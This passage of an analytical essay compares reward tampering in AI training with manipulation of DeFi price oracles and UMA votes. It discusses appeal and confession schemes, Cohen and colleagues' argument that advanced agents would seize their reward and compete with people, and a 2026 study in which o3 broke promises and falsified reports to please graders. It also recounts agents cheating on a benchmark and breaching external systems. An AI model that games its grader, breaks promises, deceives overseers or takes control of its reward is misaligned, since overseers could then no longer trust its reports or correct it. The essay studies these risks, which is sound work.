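UMA relies instead on the token's price, which it expects to collapse after a corrupt vote. Voters have to wait seven days to withdraw their tokens, so they can't easily sell before it does. But UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says attackers could probably still sell their tokens for something. If the price fell by only 10 percent, an attacker with $650,000 in tokens would lose $65,000, and the vote in the earlier example would need $10 million of stake instead of $1 million. An attacker may not have to buy tokens at all. UMA lists bribery among its known issues, and a bribe only has to exceed what the voters expect to lose by taking it.

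A few people may be enough to control a UMA vote. The 2025 survey *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* found that the top 13 UMA wallets held more than 65 percent of the votes. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets with the value of all the tokens available for voting. In 24 of these markets, the potential gain was so large that even UMA's entire stake did not satisfy their condition. The comparison favours UMA because it assumes that corrupt voters would lose their whole stake.

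Many users blamed the Ukraine result on vote manipulation by a large token holder. A Polymarket user called Tenadome disagreed, according to Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet*. Tenadome said the voters were the same large holders who vote in every dispute, and that they didn't trade on Polymarket. In this account, they ignored a clarification of the question to collect their rewards and avoid penalties.

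If a large holder had bet on "yes" and then voted for it, this was input tampering. If Tenadome is right, the voters were gaming their own reward specification, since UMA pays them to agree with the majority and they did. The contract received a false reading either way. A panel of AI judges rewarded for agreeing with one another would have the same weakness.

Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of voters backing a false answer and use them to compensate users. In their simulations, 99 percent of the markets that had enough stake needed no more than about $480 in rewards to attract voters, even when checking the facts cost each voter $4 on average. But their security guarantee depends on the reviewer, and a designer with an equally dependable reviewer for an agent's work would already have solved much of the reward tampering problem.

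### Arbitrageurs

A distorted market price can recover without a reviewer because traders make money by correcting it, and they make more when the distortion is larger. The bZx attacker left the Uniswap pool at about 106 sUSD per ETH when the going rate was 268. Ignoring fees, an arbitrageur could then have bought about 89,000 sUSD elsewhere for 331 ETH and exchanged it in the pool for 526 ETH. That trade would have returned the pool to the going rate and earned about 195 ETH, almost exactly what the attacker had overpaid there.

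Arbitrage can correct a manipulated price only if the arbitrageur has capital, a sound price elsewhere, and time to act. Werner and colleagues call an attack technical if, like the one on bZx, it leaves nobody time to react, and economic if the market can respond. Arbitrageurs help only against economic attacks, and even then they may act too late, as they did at Inverse Finance.

An agent in training normally has no rivals like arbitrageurs, and neither did the agents on the message board in July 2026. A designer can create a rival by training a second model to find the first one's tricks and letting it keep a record of every trick found so far. But the second model needs its own reward, so somebody has to decide whether its accusations are true. Nobody has to judge an arbitrageur's claim that a price is wrong, because buying from a pool whose price is already right earns nothing.

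Without such a test, the second model may learn to reject good work by reading ambiguous instructions unreasonably. The two models may also come to overlook the same errors, so that tests look thorough but pass programs that do not do the job.

### Undoing a failed transaction

A lender's contract can undo an unpaid flash loan because repayment happens on the blockchain, where the contract can check it before the transaction ends. No comparable check protects a lender that has accepted bad collateral, because its contract registers the loan as properly secured.

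The same feature makes failure cheap for attackers. The bZx attacker paid a $118.79 fee and made about $635,000. If a failed attempt had cost the same fee, the attack would have been worth trying even with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success.

In a narrow sense, a designer can reverse more in training than on a blockchain. They can reset a simulator, throw away an episode, or restore an earlier copy of the agent. But something has to detect the tampering to trigger a reversal, and a program that could detect every case could withhold the reward instead. Ward and colleagues found that unflagged cheats still spread when flagged attempts were left out of training. Resets also let the agent make millions of attempts without penalty, just as reversal lets an attacker do.

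Resetting the simulator does not undo what an agent has done outside it. OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026, but restarting the benchmark would not have restored the security of Hugging Face's systems. In finance, too, a payment cannot be reversed once it is final. Even the reviewer that Liu and colleagues propose would leave a false payout in place and only compensate the victims.

### The threat of prosecution

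The survey of prediction markets calls the law the ultimate backstop, because it can't prevent a wrong result but may compensate people for it. The law can also deter attackers if the authorities can identify them and they have money or freedom to lose. Werner and colleagues note that users' pseudonyms may leave victims without legal recourse. Identifying the attacker isn't always enough, as Eisenberg's acquittal of wire fraud showed.

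An agent in training has no assets to seize, and its run may end before anybody discovers what it did. Courts can hold the company training it responsible, which gives the company a reason to train its agents carefully but does not deter the agent.

A penalty in training also works differently from the threat of arrest. A trader who reads about Eisenberg's arrest may abandon a plan without being arrested first. An agent that learns only from its own rewards has to tamper and be penalized before its behavior changes. Language models are a partial exception, since they also learn from what they read.

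### Appeals and calibrated penalties

The OpenAI incident showed that an agent with an impossible task can get a passing mark only by cheating. Proposals from 2026 would let the agent appeal instead. It would have to supply evidence that another program could check, such as proof that a necessary file was missing, and state the probability that the appeal would succeed. Doubtful cases would go to more expensive judges and eventually to a person.

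The stated probability takes the place of a bond. If the agent states *p*, it pays a penalty of (1 − *p*)² when the appeal succeeds and *p*² when it fails. If the true chance of success is *q*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent states, so the agent does best by stating the true chance, *p* = *q*. If the true chance is 20 percent, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 20 percent and 0.65 for stating 90 percent. UMA's $750 deposit is cruder because it is the same whether somebody is certain or guessing.

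An agent could avoid this penalty by never appealing. The designer would therefore have to ask the agent for a probability at random moments, and mix in tasks known to be impossible, to check whether it objects to them.

A similar scheme would reward the agent after each task for confessing any cheating and estimating the probability that the ordinary checker had missed it. A confession with a high estimate would show the designer where the checker was weak. The reward for confessing must not affect how the agent learns to do the task, or the agent might cheat to have something to confess. Even with that separation, both kinds of training alter the same network, so learning to predict the checker's mistakes might make the agent better at exploiting them.

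These procedures would give training two things it lacks, opposing parties and a legitimate way out of an impossible task, but not independent knowledge of the truth. The formula rewards an agent for predicting the judge's decision, much as UMA rewards voters for predicting the majority. If the judge is usually right, the appeals that predict its decisions will usually be honest, but an agent can get more reward by learning any pattern in the judge's mistakes. Random audits by a better judge would reduce this advantage, though the last judge in the chain would still be unaudited.

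### Remedies that a lender cannot use

Remedies from reward design do not carry over to lending contracts. They remove the incentive to tamper by changing the agent, but the developers of a lending contract cannot change its borrowers.

Everitt and colleagues observe that nearly all of their remedies use one of two methods to keep sensitive variables out of the paths an agent optimizes. In the first, the agent judges the future by the current version of something it could change, such as its reward function. In the second, the agent pursues a hidden quantity it can't change, such as what the user really wants. Both methods determine the agent's goal.

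In the bZx attack, current-reward-function optimization would correspond to a borrower who judged every plan by the prices in force before the first trade. Such a borrower would see no benefit in moving a price. bZx could have used earlier prices in its own formula, but that would have changed what borrowers received without changing how they made plans.

Belief-based rewards would not help a lender, because a borrower asked to report the market price of sUSD would have an incentive to lie. A lender also cannot make borrowers choose their trades independently of their collateral, as decoupled feedback would require.

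A contract that is open to everyone also has to withstand its most harmful user. If a training method produces agents that tamper, the designer can change the method and start again, but a lender that deters 999 out of 1,000 traders from manipulating the price may still lose everything to the last one. Even if AI companies trained their models to refuse such attacks, the lender could not control which model an attacker used.

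### Do trained agents want reward?

All these comparisons rely on the assumption that the agent seeks reward as a trader seeks a payout. Causal influence diagrams rely on the same assumption when they represent reward as a utility that the agent maximizes. Researchers disagree about whether it holds for trained agents.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans ahead and learns its goal from the rewards it receives would interfere with how its reward is provided. Its example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera films the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent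 can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

A short calculation shows why the agent would bother. Suppose it earns *h* per step by honest work, has *N* steps left, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability *P*. If that hypothesis is true, the agent gains 1 − *h* at every step by keeping the paper there. If it is false, the agent loses at most *h* in one step and goes back to work. The test is worthwhile if

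*P*(1 − *h*)*N* > (1 − *P*)*h*.

With an honest reward of *h* = 0.9 and 1,000 steps left, a probability of just under 1 percent that tampering works is enough to justify a brief test. Ring and Orseau's agent needed about 91 percent at the same level of honest reward because it couldn't run such a test and had to choose between using its delusion box all the time and never using it.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, plans its experiments sensibly, and has no strong built-in bias towards the first hypothesis. They add that a sufficiently advanced agent could probably defeat people who tried to stop it. They conclude that such an agent would probably take control of its reward and then compete with people for resources to protect that control.

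Alexander Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) disputes the assumption that a trained agent will seek reward. The most common training methods use reward to strengthen whatever computation came before it. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's thoughts about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because nothing in its training has made it care about the button. The objection applies less to a program that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, which is closer to the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe.

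A July 2026 experiment by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provides some evidence about language models. They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without having any concept of reward, and call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards. Good behavior alone can't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model acting to please its grader behaves the same as one acting to do the right thing whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

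The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader preferred one programming style and the users or developers preferred another. They trained a second copy on the same material with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

They applied the method to several training stages of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and did not mention the grader, the results changed comparatively little over training, so the trend was not a general rise in obedience.

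Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more reward-seeking. This training widened the gap between the copies from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but had a much weaker effect in Kimi K2.5.

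These results count against a strong reading of Turner's essay, on which training would hardly ever produce an agent that cares about its reward. But they don't establish what Cohen and colleagues predict, because following a grader's supposed preferences is very different from seizing control of the grader, and o3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

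If Cohen and colleagues are right, agents closely resemble traders, and the resemblance grows as agents become more capable. Barriers around the reward would then delay tampering at best. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would work indefinitely, so they prefer to remove the incentive to tamper.

If Turner is right, an agent could have access to its reward for years and never tamper with it. The danger would be tricks that the agent stumbled on during training and that the reward then reinforced. Preventing such accidents early on would help more than any deterrent. Causal diagrams would still be useful for showing which accidents training could reinforce, but they would no longer describe what the agent was trying to do. An agent with some other goal might still tamper with its reward to stop people from changing that goal.

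If the trend that Højmark and colleagues found is general, the answer changes during training, and developers need to measure it at several stages. Penalties might then teach a model which behavior graders check without changing its goals. Announcing the checks could also have some effect, as the law does on traders who have never been arrested. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but that restraint might disappear once it believed nobody was grading it.
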